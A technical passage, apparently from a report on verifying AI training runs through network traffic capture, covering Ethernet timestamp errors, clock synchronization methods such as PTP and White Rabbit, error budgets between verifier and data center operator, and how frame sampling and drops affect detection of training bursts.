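These figures are calculations of the timestamp errors that could occur when two devices follow the rules differently, and both main entries for 400 Gb/s need correcting. IEEE 802.3's *Timestamping Accuracy Considerations*, a 2021 draft of new guidance, removes the 2.4 ns entry for lanes. At this speed, the transmitter divides the data among lanes after adding error correction, and the standard had already specified how to account for the resulting delay.

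The marker entry, by contrast, looks too low. It assumes 64 bits per marker, but *Addressing PTP timestamp accuracy for 800GBASE-ER1 with an 800GMII Extender* (Sinn, Nicholl and colleagues, 2024) includes a diagram in which a set of 400 Gb/s markers takes up eight 257-bit blocks. These last 5.12 ns, twice the figure in the table. With both corrections, the total for 400 Gb/s is 5.3 ns, almost the same as before.

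### How the 2023 standard reduces these errors

The working group responded with IEEE 802.3cx-2023, an amendment to the Ethernet standard. According to IEEE (2023), it lets devices report their delays in fractions of a nanosecond, choose which point in the frame to time, and report changes in the delay as they happen.

The amendment treats delays that follow a fixed pattern differently from other delays. Lane and error-correction delays repeat, and the receiver's pattern mirrors the transmitter's. Each device can therefore use a constant delay, which is the longest in the pattern for the transmitter and the shortest for the receiver. In de Koos's example for 100 Gb/s error correction, the transmitter adds 2.824 ns to its delay and the receiver adds nothing.

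Markers and idles don't produce mirrored delays, so the physical layer has to report each change to the circuit that writes the timestamp. A receiver then calculates:

timestamp = clock reading − *D* − *n* × *b*

Here *D* is the constant delay, *n* is the number of bits by which markers or idles have lengthened the delay for this frame (negative if they have shortened it), and *b* is the time per bit. At 400 Gb/s, *b* is 0.0025 ns, so a shift of 2,048 bits changes the timestamp by 5.12 ns.

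A capture device behind a passive tap can use the same method, because it receives the same signal as the link's intended receiver. The timestamp then gives the frame's position in the sender's original stream, plus a constant, rather than the moment when a particular bit crossed the fiber. It therefore preserves the gaps between frames as the sender's MAC produced them.

A device that ignores the amendment would rarely disrupt PTP because, according to the IEEE 802.3 draft, a PTP message seldom coincides with a marker and the software may filter out the resulting error. But a capture device timestamps every frame. At 400 Gb/s, a set of markers arrives about every 105 microseconds, so on a full link every set could distort the timestamps of some frames.

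Errors like this have occurred in commercial equipment. Calnex, which makes instruments for testing network timing, reports in its *Paragon-neo* compliance notes that the instrument, when running older software, sometimes failed to correct for markers at speeds up to 100 Gb/s. This caused errors of up to 12.8 ns. The errors could be several hours apart, so a short test could easily have missed them.

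Altera, which makes FPGAs, had a similar problem with a ready-made Ethernet circuit for its chips. Altera's *Why am I seeing accuracy results greater than specified with the F-tile* reports that timestamp errors could exceed the specified limit at 100 and 200 Gb/s when error correction was off. The problem began with version 22.2 of its design software, and Altera fixed it in version 25.1. A capture card built on such a circuit would have the same error, so a verifier would need to know which software version the maker used, as well as which chip.

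### New problems at 800 Gb/s and 1.6 Tb/s

Most links keep the original error correction from end to end, but some newer ones correct errors in segments. On these, an optical module corrects the errors, removes the markers, and encodes the data again for the fiber. The module at the far end does the reverse and puts markers back for the chip behind it. If it puts them in different places, the gaps between frames change.

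De Koos (2023), in *Timestamping across an 800GE MII Extender*, calculated that the delay through a single 800 Gb/s MII extender varies by 5.12 ns. A diagram in Parkholm's *Consideration of timestamp accuracy with MII-extender in coherent 800GBASE-ER1* (2023) shows that the delay can vary by more than 10 ns when a link has an extender at each end. The 2023 amendment can't correct this, because its method works only if the markers and error-correction blocks reach the receiver in the positions where the sender originally put them.

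As a simple remedy, De Koos proposed leaving the markers in the same places as the data passes through the device. A commenter asked for 802.3df, the standard for the first generation of 800 Gb/s Ethernet, to allow this. The IEEE 802.3 task force agreed that the proposed text made sense for timing but rejected it for lack of consensus, arguing that it belonged with the other timing rules.

The task force for 802.3dj, the draft standard that covers 1.6 Tb/s and newer 800 Gb/s links, continued work on the problem. Sinn and colleagues proposed that the transmitter count the blocks since the last set of markers and send this number in unused header bytes, so that the receiver would know exactly where to put the markers back. In *Improving 800GBASE-ER PCS PTP accuracy*, Huber (2024) argued against making this mandatory, because not every user of these links needs such accuracy and a link still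 works if only one end has the feature. The feature was still optional in wording that IEEE 802.3 (2024) participants discussed that December.

A verifier inside a single data center may never encounter this problem, because it affects a type of link designed for 20 to 40 kilometers. Sinn and colleagues expected the other links in the draft to achieve good accuracy by following the normal timing rules. The problem matters more for a training run spread over several sites, although a few nanoseconds are negligible next to the roughly 100 microseconds light takes to cross 20 kilometers of fiber.

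Some links in the 802.3dj draft also add a second layer of error correction, which could cause a much larger timestamp error. The transmitter splits the data among three paths. The first adds no delay, while the other two delay the data by the length of four or eight error-correction blocks, so that a brief disturbance on the fiber damages several blocks slightly instead of ruining one. He, Lyu and de Koos (2024) calculated in *Timestamp Accuracy for Inner FEC sublayers* that the difference in delay could make a timestamp uncertain by up to 216.8 ns, depending on which path the start of the frame takes.

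This delay is also mirrored, because data that takes the slowest path in the transmitter takes the fastest in the receiver. It therefore cancels out if both devices follow the 2023 method. However, He and colleagues found that a smaller difference might remain, because a receiver can undo one of the steps in two equally valid ways whose delays differ by up to 4.5 ns. The maker has to include this difference in the delay the device reports.

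De Koos (2026), in *176.10*, found that the draft instructions in March 2026 still didn't fully specify which bit to time when the transmitter combines several logical lanes into one physical lane. Depending on the bit, the delay could differ by about 0.65 to 1.36 ns, which is longer than the time between the smallest frames at 1.6 Tb/s.

The task force asked in July to extend its project, according to D'Ambrosia's *IEEE P802.3dj Task Force Closing Report* (2026). Manufacturers were already shipping 1.6 Tb/s ports in large numbers, so much of the early equipment was built before the timing rules were final. A verifier should test how these devices behave instead of relying on the final standard.

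### What the makers specify

Product specifications usually emphasize resolution rather than accuracy. For a 10 Gb/s capture card, Cisco (2021) lists a resolution of 0.25 ns and a standard deviation of 0.2 ns. The standard deviation describes how much repeated measurements scatter, so it would be the same if every timestamp were 5 ns late. Cisco also states how closely the card's clock can follow an external reference, but not how far a timestamp may be from the time the frame left the fiber.

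The file format can also limit timestamp resolution. Cisco's free capture software records timestamps in one-nanosecond steps in standard files and keeps finer digits only in an extended format.

LDA Technologies sells a 100 Gb/s device called NeoTap X, which timestamps traffic from taps and combines it into fewer streams. A-Team Insight's *LDA Technologies Launches NeoTap X and Neo X Timestamping and Tap Aggregation* reports "100-picosecond timestamping precision", or 0.1 ns, and "regulatory-grade accuracy", but gives no number for the accuracy. The rules for stock exchanges allow errors of up to 100 microseconds, so a device could meet them with errors a million times larger than the advertised 100 picoseconds.

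The description "nanosecond timestamps" on a 400 Gb/s device is similarly vague. It could mean that the clock counts in steps of one nanosecond, that repeated measurements agree to within a nanosecond, or that each timestamp is within a nanosecond of the true time. Only the last describes accuracy, and it is hard to meet, since an uncorrected marker alone can cause an error of 5 ns. A buyer should ask for the constant error and the largest variation, at the exact link speed and with the error correction the link uses.

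Ordinary 400 and 800 Gb/s network cards can also take hardware timestamps, because PTP needs them. They have the same problems with markers, lanes and error correction as capture cards. Telecom limits give a rough idea of what careful design can achieve. A Class C clock may have a constant error of at most 10 ns in either direction, and its total error may never exceed 30 ns. These limits apply to clocks that pass time along a network, so they don't guarantee how accurately captured frames are timestamped. Still, the limits would be about a thousand times tighter than a verifier needs to match bursts.

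A card that supports PTP may timestamp only PTP's own messages. Software would then have to timestamp all other frames later, after they have waited in queues. Even Cisco's capture card, which timestamps every frame it receives, timestamps only the most recent frame it sends. A verifier who uses an ordinary card needs one that timestamps every received frame at full speed.

The verifier could check two devices by splitting one signal between them over fibers of equal length. Both would timestamp the same frames, so any difference between their timestamps would come from the devices or their clocks. This test wouldn't reveal an error that both devices share, but such an error cancels out when the verifier compares their records.

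### When timestamp errors affect the order of frames

An error of 5 ns is longer than the time between the smallest frames but much shorter than the time between large ones:

| Link speed | Time between smallest frames | 5 ns equals | Time between RoCE frames (4,096 bytes of data) | 5 ns equals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 Gb/s | 1.68 ns | 3 frames | 83.6 ns | 6% of a frame |
| 800 Gb/s | 0.84 ns | 6 frames | 41.8 ns | 12% of a frame |
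| 1.6 Tb/s | 0.42 ns | 12 frames | 20.9 ns | 24% of a frame |

On a single link, the timestamp error shouldn't put even the smallest frames in the wrong order. The device reads its clock as each frame passes, so a later frame can't get an earlier reading. If the device always subtracts the same delay, markers and idles can distort the gaps between timestamps but can't reverse their order. Only a faulty correction or a clock that jumps backward could do that.

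When a card divides the frames from one link among several queues so that several processor cores can share the work, as Cisco's card does, the software has to restore the original order. It can do this from the timestamps alone if no two are the same. A clock that counts in whole nanoseconds can give each of the smallest frames its own timestamp at 400 Gb/s, but not at 800 Gb/s or above. The simplest solution is for the card to number the frames before it divides them.

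Combining records from different links is harder, because the frames can be ordered only by their timestamps. This is also true of the two directions of one cable. If a frame passes on link A 2 ns before another passes on link B, but A's timestamp is 3 ns late and B's is 2 ns early, the record shows them in the wrong order.

Large frames don't avoid this problem, because frames on two different links can pass at almost the same time even when the frames on each link are far apart. If each timestamp can be off by 5 ns in either direction, the order is certain only when the two timestamps differ by more than 10 ns. On two full 400 Gb/s links with unrelated timing, about 24% of the RoCE frames on one link would have a frame on the other within 10 ns. At 800 Gb/s the share would be about 48%, and at 1.6 Tb/s about 96%. These figures assume perfectly synchronized clocks, and any offset between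 the clocks would add to the uncertainty.

The device also has to timestamp frames before it combines several links into one stream. Otherwise, a frame may wait for a frame from another link to finish before getting its timestamp. Waiting for a single RoCE frame would add 84 ns at 400 Gb/s, many times the error from markers.

A verifier rarely needs to know the order of two frames that pass within 10 ns of each other on different links. Light travels about two meters through fiber in that time, and an accelerator needs microseconds to receive data and send a result, so neither frame could have been a response to the other.

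## Keeping clocks at separate capture points in agreement

Timestamps from two capture devices are comparable only if the devices' clocks agree, and clocks left alone drift apart. An ordinary quartz oscillator can gain or lose up to 100 microseconds every second, according to *Sundial*, a 2020 paper by Li, Kumar and colleagues on timekeeping in data centers. Two clocks drifting at that rate in opposite directions would be 10 microseconds apart after a twentieth of a second. Matching bursts across links requires an offset no larger than tens of microseconds, so each device has to keep comparing its clock with a reference. A device behind a passive tap has no transmitter on the link it records, so the verifier needs a separate connection for timing.

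### How PTP measures the offset

PTP is the most widely available way to do this in data centers. The reference and the capture device exchange two messages and record four times:

1. The reference sends a message and notes the time on its own clock, *t*1, which it also passes to the device.
2. The device notes when the message arrives by its own clock, *t*2.
3. The device sends a message back and notes the time, *t*3.
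4. The reference notes when that message arrives, *t*4, and tells the device.

If the device's clock is ahead, the first journey seems too long by the offset and the return journey seems too short by the same amount. If both journeys really take equally long, the device can calculate the offset and the delay:

offset = ((*t*2 − *t*1) − (*t*4 − *t*3)) / 2

delay = ((*t*2 − *t*1) + (*t*4 − *t*3)) / 2

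A timing message takes about 1,000 ns to travel each way through 200 meters of fiber. If a device's clock is 400 ns ahead, the outward trip appears to take 1,400 ns and the return trip 600 ns. Half the difference is 400 ns, so the device sets its clock back by that much.

The method gives the wrong offset when the two journeys take different times. An extra 10 meters of fiber in the outward direction adds about 50 ns, so the outward journey appears to take 1,450 ns and the formula gives an offset of 425 ns. The error is half the difference between the two delays, or 25 ns here. Repeating the exchange doesn't help, because the error is the same each time. *SyncWise* (Lei, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists other causes of unequal delays, such as the signal processing inside optical transceivers and the distance on a network card between its oscillator and the point where it takes timestamps. Technicians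 have to measure these fixed differences and enter a correction.

Queues are easier to deal with because a message that waits behind other traffic takes longer than usual, and the software can keep only the fastest measurements.

### Carrying time through switches

When the reference and the device are several switches apart, the switches can act as boundary clocks or transparent clocks. A boundary clock sets its own time from the reference and then acts as the reference for the equipment below it. A transparent clock instead measures how long each PTP message spent inside the switch and reports this, so that the receiver can subtract it. NVIDIA says this time is typically under a microsecond. Even an oscillator that is wrong by 100 microseconds per second would mismeasure a microsecond by only 0.1 ns.

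Each boundary clock adds its own error to the one it inherits. Calnex's *ITU-T G.8271.1 (Network Limits - FTS) One-Page Summary* gives a telephone network example that allows an error of up to 1,100 ns at the end of a chain of clocks. Half of that, 550 ns, covers the clocks' constant errors and equals the combined limit for eleven clocks of the loosest class. Another 250 ns covers unequal fibers. A data center needs a much shorter chain and can use better clocks.

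The strictest classes are C and D. Class C has the 30 ns limit mentioned earlier. ITU-T (2023), the United Nations body that sets telecom standards, gives Class D a limit of 5 ns, measured after a filter has smoothed out variations faster than about ten seconds. A single timestamp from a Class D clock could therefore be off by more than 5 ns.

The 2023 text sets these limits for links of up to 100 Gb/s and leaves faster ones "for further study". ITU-T's *Summary* (2025) of the latest amendment doesn't mention extending the limits to faster links. This shouldn't be a problem for a verifier, because timing messages are tiny and can travel over a separate 1 or 10 Gb/s network, whatever the speed of the tapped links.

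### Drift between corrections and after losing the reference

After each correction, the clock starts to drift again. Li and colleagues calculate how far it could be from the reference:

maximum error = fixed error + time since the last correction × maximum drift rate

The assumed maximum drift is 200 microseconds per second, twice the oscillators' specification, because temperature affects how much they drift. A cooling failure at one data center pushed oscillators past that maximum, and the operator had to shut down many machines. AI clusters produce a lot of heat, so a verifier should expect similar problems.

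By this formula, a device that receives a message from the reference every 2 seconds, PTP's default in the paper's tests, could be off by 400 microseconds just before the next correction. With a message every 15 milliseconds, the shortest interval the paper mentions for PTP, it could be off by 3 microseconds. The typical error is much smaller, because a device can measure how fast its oscillator runs and compensate. Lei and colleagues report that at a given temperature a clock's rate stays close to a central value, and that the rapid fluctuations around it are negligible when averaged over seconds.

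If the reference disappears, the device has to rely on what it has learned. Engineers call this holdover. How long it can last depends on the oscillator:

| Clock | Error in its rate | Time until it is 10 microseconds off |
|---|---|---|
| Quartz, uncorrected | 100 parts per million | 0.1 seconds |
| Quartz that has learned its own rate | 0.1 parts per million (assumed) | 100 seconds |
| Rubidium atomic clock, after 20 years without adjustment | 5 parts per billion | 33 minutes |
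| Rubidium atomic clock, recently adjusted | 0.01 parts per billion (assumed) | 11.6 days |

The 20-year figure comes from *Precise synchronization of a free-running Rubidium atomic clock with GPS Time* (2024), which reports that its clock's aging is below that level. Atomic clocks cost too much to put in every device, but a verifier needs only one or two per building.

### A pulse cable and White Rabbit

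The simplest alternative to PTP is a cable that carries one electrical pulse per second from the reference to each capture device. The device records its clock reading when the pulse arrives and corrects the clock. If the clock has counted 1,000,020,000 ns since the last pulse, it is running 20 parts per million fast, so the device can correct the rate too. A pulse doesn't indicate which second it marks, so the device needs the approximate time from another source.

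The pulse takes about 5 ns to travel each meter of cable, so a 100-meter cable makes the clock 500 ns late unless someone enters the cable's delay. If two devices have cables of equal length, both clocks are late by the same amount and the offset between them is unaffected. But the delay can't be measured from a one-way signal, and nothing in the signal would show that someone had replaced the cable with a longer one.

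White Rabbit, which began at the physics laboratory CERN, is the most accurate of the established methods. The Open Hardware Repository's *White-Rabbit -> Synchronization* describes it as combining three techniques. PTP provides the four timestamps. Synchronous Ethernet makes every device run at the rate of the incoming signal, so the clocks no longer drift against one another. A phase detector measures the remaining difference, which is only a fraction of a clock cycle. After technicians calibrate the fixed delays, the clocks agree to within a nanosecond. According to CERN, the PTP standard now includes White Rabbit as an option called High Accuracy.

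The 2024 paper on the rubidium clock also compared the pulses from two White Rabbit switches joined by 100 meters of fiber. The pulses were 165 picoseconds apart before calibration and 60 after. In a longer test, CERN's *White Rabbit* (2025) reports that a signal sent to one of CERN's particle detectors varied by less than 37 picoseconds during stable periods and stayed within 60 picoseconds across several runs of the accelerator. The CERN figures measure how steady the timing was, not how far it was from the true time.

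Changes in the delay of the fiber itself hardly matter inside a building. In Back (2026), the delay of a 14-kilometer fiber varied by about 200 picoseconds over two weeks. Under similar conditions, the delay of a 100-meter fiber would vary by between 1 and 2 picoseconds.

White Rabbit runs over 1 Gb/s Ethernet and needs its own switches, so a 400 Gb/s capture card would probably not support it directly. A White Rabbit receiver could sit next to the card and pass the time to it as pulses over a short cable.

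### What data center operators achieve

Data center operators want accurate clocks, partly because their databases can process transactions faster when the servers' clocks agree more closely. They want this accuracy on the equipment they already have, without buying a separate timing network.

Geng, Liu and colleagues presented Huygens, a software system for synchronizing clocks, in *Exploiting a Natural Network Effect for Scalable, Fine-grained Clock Synchronization* (2018). Li and colleagues say it reaches a precision better than 100 ns by using machine learning to estimate the one-way delay between servers. But it corrects the clocks only every 2 seconds, so the guaranteed limit on clock error rises to 400 microseconds between corrections at the maximum drift rate Li and colleagues assume.

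Sundial, built by Li and colleagues, prioritizes a guaranteed limit on clock error. Each switch and network card uses hardware to exchange timing messages with its direct neighbors every 90 microseconds. A device sends a message onward only after receiving one, so a break anywhere in the chain soon stops messages to every device below it. A device that receives no message for 185 microseconds switches to a backup neighbor chosen in advance. On 552 servers, the maximum error for the device furthest from the reference was 43 ns, made up of 25 ns of fixed error and 18 ns of possible drift. When the researchers made the reference fail, the maximum rose to 103 ns. Both maximums are limits calculated from the formula above, not measured offsets.

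Google's newer system, Firefly, has no single reference for internal timing. *Firefly* (Dalal and Li, 2026) explains that each network card compares its time with a randomly chosen set of others and adjusts toward them until the whole group agrees. A separate process keeps the group close to Coordinated Universal Time. The software discards measurements that queues probably delayed and looks for network paths whose two directions take about the same time. Google reports offsets below 10 ns between network cards, and oscilloscope measurements of the cards' pulses agree. But Google used its latest network technology, so a data center with older switches might do worse.

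In *SyncWise*, a talk on the paper mentioned earlier, Lei (2026) objects that averaging over many clocks doesn't tightly limit the worst-case error. SyncWise works in networks whose optical switches keep changing the connections, and each device waits for a connection to a good clock. In simulations of 108 racks, its largest error was 9 ns. Lei and colleagues report that this was 39.9% of Firefly's largest error, so Firefly's would be about 23 ns. That doesn't contradict Google's figure, since the largest error in a simulation can be much larger than the typical error.

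| Method | Reported figure | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| PTP, Class C | 30 ns per clock | Limit in a standard, links up to 100 Gb/s |
| PTP, Class D | 5 ns per clock | Limit in a standard, after filtering |
| White Rabbit | 0.06 ns | Measured between two switches, 100 m of fiber |
| Huygens | Under 100 ns | Precision in normal operation |
| Sundial | 43 ns, or 103 ns after a failure | Calculated maximum on 552 servers |
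| Firefly | Under 10 ns | Between network cards, checked by oscilloscope |
| SyncWise | 9 ns | Largest error in simulation |

Other operators report less. AWS's *Amazon Time Sync Service now supports Nanosecond Hardware Packet Timestamps* (2025) announced that its network hardware could attach a 64-bit timestamp with "nanosecond precision" to every incoming packet, which describes resolution rather than accuracy. Two months earlier, *Democratizing and Scaling Accurate Time for Distributed Applications* (Levinson and Ridoux, 2025) had described Amazon's clocks as accurate in the microsecond range, which would still be enough to match bursts.

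Meta (2022) designed its PTP system so that a single time server could supply up to a million clients, far more than a verifier would need. Meta's *Simple Precision Time Protocol* (2024) describes a simplified version of PTP that performed about as well as the standard one while using less computing and network traffic.

### An error budget for two capture points in one building

The following estimate is an original calculation for two capture devices at opposite ends of a hall, each connected by 100 meters of fiber to a reference clock in the middle. It uses the previous section's figure of 5 ns for the error in timestamping a frame at 400 Gb/s, and assumes that technicians have measured the fibers imperfectly. The White Rabbit column assumes that calibration has removed any difference between the two directions of the timing link.

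| Source of error, for each device | PTP with Class C clocks | White Rabbit |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamping the frame | 5 ns | 5 ns |
| Clock | 30 ns | 1 ns |
| Timing fibers that differ by 2 m | 5 ns | none |
| Fiber from splitter to receiver, mismeasured by 1 m | 5 ns | 5 ns |
| **Largest difference between the two records** | **90 ns** | **22 ns** |

The last row adds up both devices' errors for the worst case, in which every error is at its limit and the two devices' errors have opposite signs. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the square root of the sum of their squares is about 44 ns for PTP and 10 ns for White Rabbit.

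Even 90 ns is less than a hundredth of 10 microseconds, so ordinary PTP equipment is accurate enough to match bursts. It is also just accurate enough to give the right order in the earlier example, where a frame takes 150 ns to cross 30 meters of fiber. Measuring how long one frame waited for another in a switch would require an offset of no more than about 10 ns, which neither method guarantees. With White Rabbit, the clocks contribute the least to the total, so buying better ones would be a waste of money unless the timestamps and fiber measurements also improved.

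Mistakes could easily outweigh everything in the table. Forgetting to correct for the delay of a 100-meter pulse cable adds 500 ns of error. If a device loses its reference without having measured its clock's rate, drift can exceed the entire PTP error budget in under a millisecond.

### Whose clock, and whose fibers

The prover owns the building and operates its network. Google's systems run on the operator's own switches and network cards, so using them here would give the prover control of the verifier's clocks.

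They also mainly guard against accidents. In Sundial, a device that receives an implausible time switches to its backup neighbor. If the backup's time is plausible, the first neighbor's clock was probably broken. If the backup's time is also implausible, the device treats its own clock as faulty and stops taking part. This works when clocks break at random, but not if the same party controls both neighbors.

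It matters little whose clock is the reference, because an error shared by all the capture devices doesn't change the offsets between them. A shared error would affect only comparisons with the prover's logs, where a few milliseconds would do no harm. The parties could agree on a reference clock in a sealed enclosure that both have inspected, and the prover could timestamp its logs from the same clock. PTP can choose a reference automatically, based on each clock's self-reported quality, but the verifier should turn this feature off and name the reference in advance.

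The path from the reference to the devices needs more protection, because a change in the delay on one path shifts one clock and not the others. The verifier could realistically have its own timing fibers. One pair could serve all the capture devices of a 256-GPU unit if the devices are close together and share a receiver through short pulse cables. The verifier would inspect and measure the fibers and seal the connectors.

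The prover may object to a two-way link between the verifier's devices, since it could carry secrets. A splitter would let the prover read every message, but as Cankaya points out about the gateway, the prover can't verify the last digits of a timestamp, so secrets could be hidden there. A pulse cable that runs only toward the capture devices avoids this problem, but its delay can't be measured over the cable itself.

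In two-way timing, the error from unequal delays is half their difference. Neither delay can be less than zero, so the error can never exceed half the round trip. PTP measures the round trip as (*t*2 − *t*1) + (*t*4 − *t*3), in which the clock offset cancels out. Over 100 meters of fiber the round trip is about 1,000 ns, so unequal delays can make the clock at most 500 ns wrong, even if the verifier knows nothing else about the fiber. An added delay would lengthen the measured round trip. The limit on the error holds only if nobody can forge a message or answer it early, so the messages should carry digital signatures, and each reply should repeat a random number from the request.

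### Checking the reference with satellites and atomic clocks

Satellite navigation signals provide time from a source the prover doesn't operate, but the receiver's antenna would still be on the prover's roof. Meta found that the delay between the antenna and its time servers was typically a few hundred nanoseconds and constant, so the server could correct for it. The verifier would have to measure this delay independently and seal the cable.

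Satellite reception can also fail or be wrong. WSTS's *Feeding Local PTPv2 and NTP Branches with Accurate Time* (2026), a summary of a timing conference talk, calls satellite time a single point of failure for many networks and proposes distributing time over a White Rabbit network instead. *Unrepeated White Rabbit Time Synchronisation over a 300 km Optical Fibre Link* (Amies-King and Lucamarini, 2025) reports sub-nanosecond accuracy over 300 km of fiber with no equipment along the way. The link worked 99.86% of the time, which would leave about 12 hours a year when the building had to rely on its own clocks. A verifier could bring in time from a national laboratory this way, but the fiber would be another connection out of the data center, and the scheme for monitoring the edge requires every such connection to be monitored.

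A rubidium clock that the verifier brings into the building needs no outside connection and can reveal a jump in satellite time, although it can't provide the true time indefinitely. With the rate error assumed in the table for a recently adjusted clock, it would be off by at most 2.6 microseconds after three days. If satellite time moved by 50 microseconds overnight, the verifier would know that something was wrong.

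To compare several sources, the verifier can use a method that Li and colleagues attribute to Marzullo. Each source gives a range that should contain the true time, so if all the sources are right, the true time lies where the ranges overlap. If satellite time puts the reference between 0.2 microseconds slow and 0.3 microseconds fast, and the rubidium clock puts it between 2 microseconds slow and 3 microseconds fast, the two agree. If time received over a fiber from outside then puts the reference 40 microseconds fast, at least one source is wrong. Majority voting helps in that case only if the sources fail independently, which three antennas on the same roof would not.

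### Checking clocks against the captured traffic

The traffic also provides a test that needs no timing equipment. Some frames pass two capture points, and if a frame's timestamp at the second is earlier than at the first, the clocks disagree.

Suppose the timestamps show that the fastest frame from point A to point B takes 2.1 microseconds and the fastest from B to A takes 1.9. B's clock can then be at most 2.1 microseconds ahead of A's and at most 1.9 behind. The PTP formula gives a best estimate of 0.1 microseconds ahead. If B's clock jumps forward by 8 microseconds, the fastest frame from A appears to take 10.1 microseconds to reach B, and the fastest frame from B appears to reach A 6.1 microseconds before it left. The verifier can recognize this as impossible without knowing anything about the switches in between. Congestion or deliberate delay can widen the limits on the offset but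 can't make them wrong.

A clock jump of less than 2 microseconds wouldn't produce an impossible result, but the shortest measured transit times would rise in one direction and fall by the same amount in the other. A route change could occasionally look similar, but an error that small is harmless for matching bursts.

With more capture points, the verifier can also find out which clock is wrong. If B disagrees with A and C while A and C agree with each other, the fault is probably at B. To check the paths, the verifier can add the estimated offsets from A to B, B to C and C back to A. The sum should be zero whatever the clocks show, because an error in B's clock raises one estimate and lowers the next by the same amount. A sum of 0.3 microseconds would point to unequal path delays rather than a bad clock. This consistency is the "network effect" in the title of the Huygens paper.

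This requires both devices to record the times of individual frames and an identifier for each, such as a hash of the payload. The hash should exclude the header because switches change parts of it. RoCE resends lost frames, so the verifier should use only frames that appear once at each point, and also has to be sure that both devices recorded the same frame rather than two identical copies. For that reason, the test works best as a supplement to sealed timing fibers.

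A device that only counts bytes would also have to hash an occasional frame, perhaps a few hundred per second. The record would then be usable even if the device's clock was wrong, because the verifier could estimate the offset for each short stretch of traffic and correct the timestamps afterward, to within about 2 microseconds in this example.

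## How much frame loss each use can tolerate

Even perfect clocks don't help with frames that never reach the record. Frames can be missing for three reasons:

- Random sampling: the verifier deliberately records a randomly chosen share of the frames.
- Scattered drops: single frames go missing here and there, for example when the light is too weak for error correction to repair a block.
- Peak drops: long runs of frames go missing because traffic arrives faster than the device can handle it.

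Scattered drops leave an unplanned random sample, so a device that misses 1% of frames at random has in effect taken a 99% sample. Peak drops are different, because the share of frames lost depends on the traffic.

### Why peak drops do the most harm to detection

Suppose a gradient exchange fills a 400 Gb/s link for 0.39 seconds every ten seconds, and the link carries 40 Gb/s of other traffic in between. A capture device that can handle only 100 Gb/s would record all of the other traffic but only a quarter of each burst, missing 22% of the traffic overall.

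If the device had missed the same 22% at random, the measured traffic rate in the bursts would still be ten times the rate between them, and dividing every count by 0.78 would restore the true volumes. When the drops occur at the peaks, the measured ratio falls to 2.5, and no single correction factor works for both the bursts and the traffic between them. The verifier would also measure each burst as 4.9 gigabytes instead of 19.7, and conclude that each accelerator's gradient covers 1.25 billion parameters instead of 5 billion.

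The rhythm is still visible in this example. But if the other traffic also reached 100 Gb/s, the record would be a flat line.

Frame loss can remove more detail from captures of real training traffic. *HyGra* (2026), a paper on a simulator for training networks, describes bandwidth that alternates between fluctuating and steady phases and drops quickly to zero as the last batches leave the pipeline. A capture device working at its limit would record the fluctuating phases as steady.

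Records from other links may not fill the gap, because the accelerators in a collective all send at about the same time and could overload every capture device at once. A prover can also cause drops at traffic peaks by sending a flood of tiny frames while a hidden job exchanges its gradients.

### Estimating volume from a random sample

A device that only adds up bytes doesn't need to sample, but a verifier who also wants addresses and timestamps may choose to record only some frames.

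If *n* frames pass in an interval and the device records each with probability *s*, it records *sn* on average. The verifier divides the recorded number by *s* to estimate *n*. *Online Encrypted Skype Identification Based on an Updating Mechanism* (2022) shows that this estimate is right on average. The recorded number typically varies by √(*sn*(1 − *s*)), so the relative error is:

√(*sn*(1 − *s*)) / *sn* ≈ 1/√(*sn*) when *s* is small

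On a full 400 Gb/s link, with its 12 million RoCE frames per second, 1-in-1,000 sampling gives these errors:

| Interval | Frames on the link | Frames recorded | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ms | 1.2 million | 1,200 | 2.9% |
| 10 ms | 120,000 | 120 | 9% |
| 1 ms | 12,000 | 12 | 29% |
| 0.1 ms | 1,200 | 1.2 | 91% |

The error in bytes is somewhat larger if frame sizes vary. At 800 Gb/s, twice as many frames pass in each interval, so the same sampling rate gives an error about 30% smaller.

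Sampling also limits timing precision. At a sampling rate of 1 in 1,000, recorded frames on a full link are 84 microseconds apart on average, so the verifier can't reliably locate the start of a burst more precisely than that, even with a perfect clock. Matching bursts to within ten microseconds would require recording about one frame in 100.

### Finding a period in sampled traffic

Detecting a regular rhythm is much easier than measuring the exact volume in one interval, because the errors average out over many repetitions. In the earlier example of a burst every ten seconds on an otherwise idle link, the autocorrelation peak was 0.98. Sampling one frame in 1,000 would lower it by less than 0.001. Even sampling one frame in a million would leave about five frames per burst, and the peak would still be about 0.5.

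Detecting a weaker rhythm takes more data. If traffic rises by only 10% during each burst, a 9% error in a 10-millisecond interval is almost as large as the change. Averaging the same interval across 100 training steps would reduce the error to 0.9%.

*A Signal Processing View on Packet Sampling and Anomaly Detection* (Brauckhoff, Salamatian and May, 2010) calculates how random sampling affects the frequencies in a traffic record. Sampling adds equal noise at every frequency, so it can hide a periodic pattern but doesn't tend to create a false one. The signal-to-noise ratio is proportional to *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the sampling rate. Sampling 1 in 1,000 packets instead of 1 in 10 therefore cuts the ratio by a factor of about 110.

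Adding up traffic in time bins can create a false rhythm, even if no frames are missing. In one test, a real peak at 300 cycles per second produced a false one at 52. If small bursts repeat every 110 milliseconds and the verifier uses 100-millisecond bins, the counts rise and fall every 1.1 seconds, which the verifier could mistake for a 1.1-second training step. Shorter bins would prevent this mistake.

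Brauckhoff and her colleagues instead used a filter that removes fast variations before the software takes its regular readings. They inserted 20 artificial five-second surges into real traffic, each adding 10% to the average volume. Their detector found all 20 with the filter, even with 1-in-20 packet sampling, but at most 60% with ordinary one-second bins, even when it had every packet.

The device has to choose frames at random. *Revisiting the Issues On Netflow Sample and Export Performance* (2007) reports that routers nearly always pick every *N*th packet, which may preserve the packet rate but can severely distort other statistics. A prover who knew that the device recorded every thousandth frame could make those frames tiny and all the others large. The frame count would be right, but the estimated byte count would be far too low.

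Even random sampling measures single messages poorly. *Towards Informative Statistical Flow Inversion* (2007) gives the example of two-packet flows whose packets are each sampled with probability one half. A quarter of the flows disappear from the record, and half appear to contain only one packet. With 1-in-1,000 sampling, a 512 KiB message, which fills 128 frames, would be missed entirely 88% of the time. A 268-megabyte transfer of activations would leave about 66 frames in the record, so its estimated size would typically be 12% off. The method Jiang and colleagues used to tell pipeline traffic from data-parallel traffic compares exact flow sizes, so it would probably fail on sampled data.

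### Experiments with incomplete records

*Is Sampled Data Sufficient for Anomaly Detection?* (Mai, Chuah and colleagues, 2006) tested an existing method for detecting sudden surges in traffic. The method found 21 surges in the number of new flows per second in 17 hours of traffic from an internet backbone link. The researchers then repeated the test on random samples of the packets.

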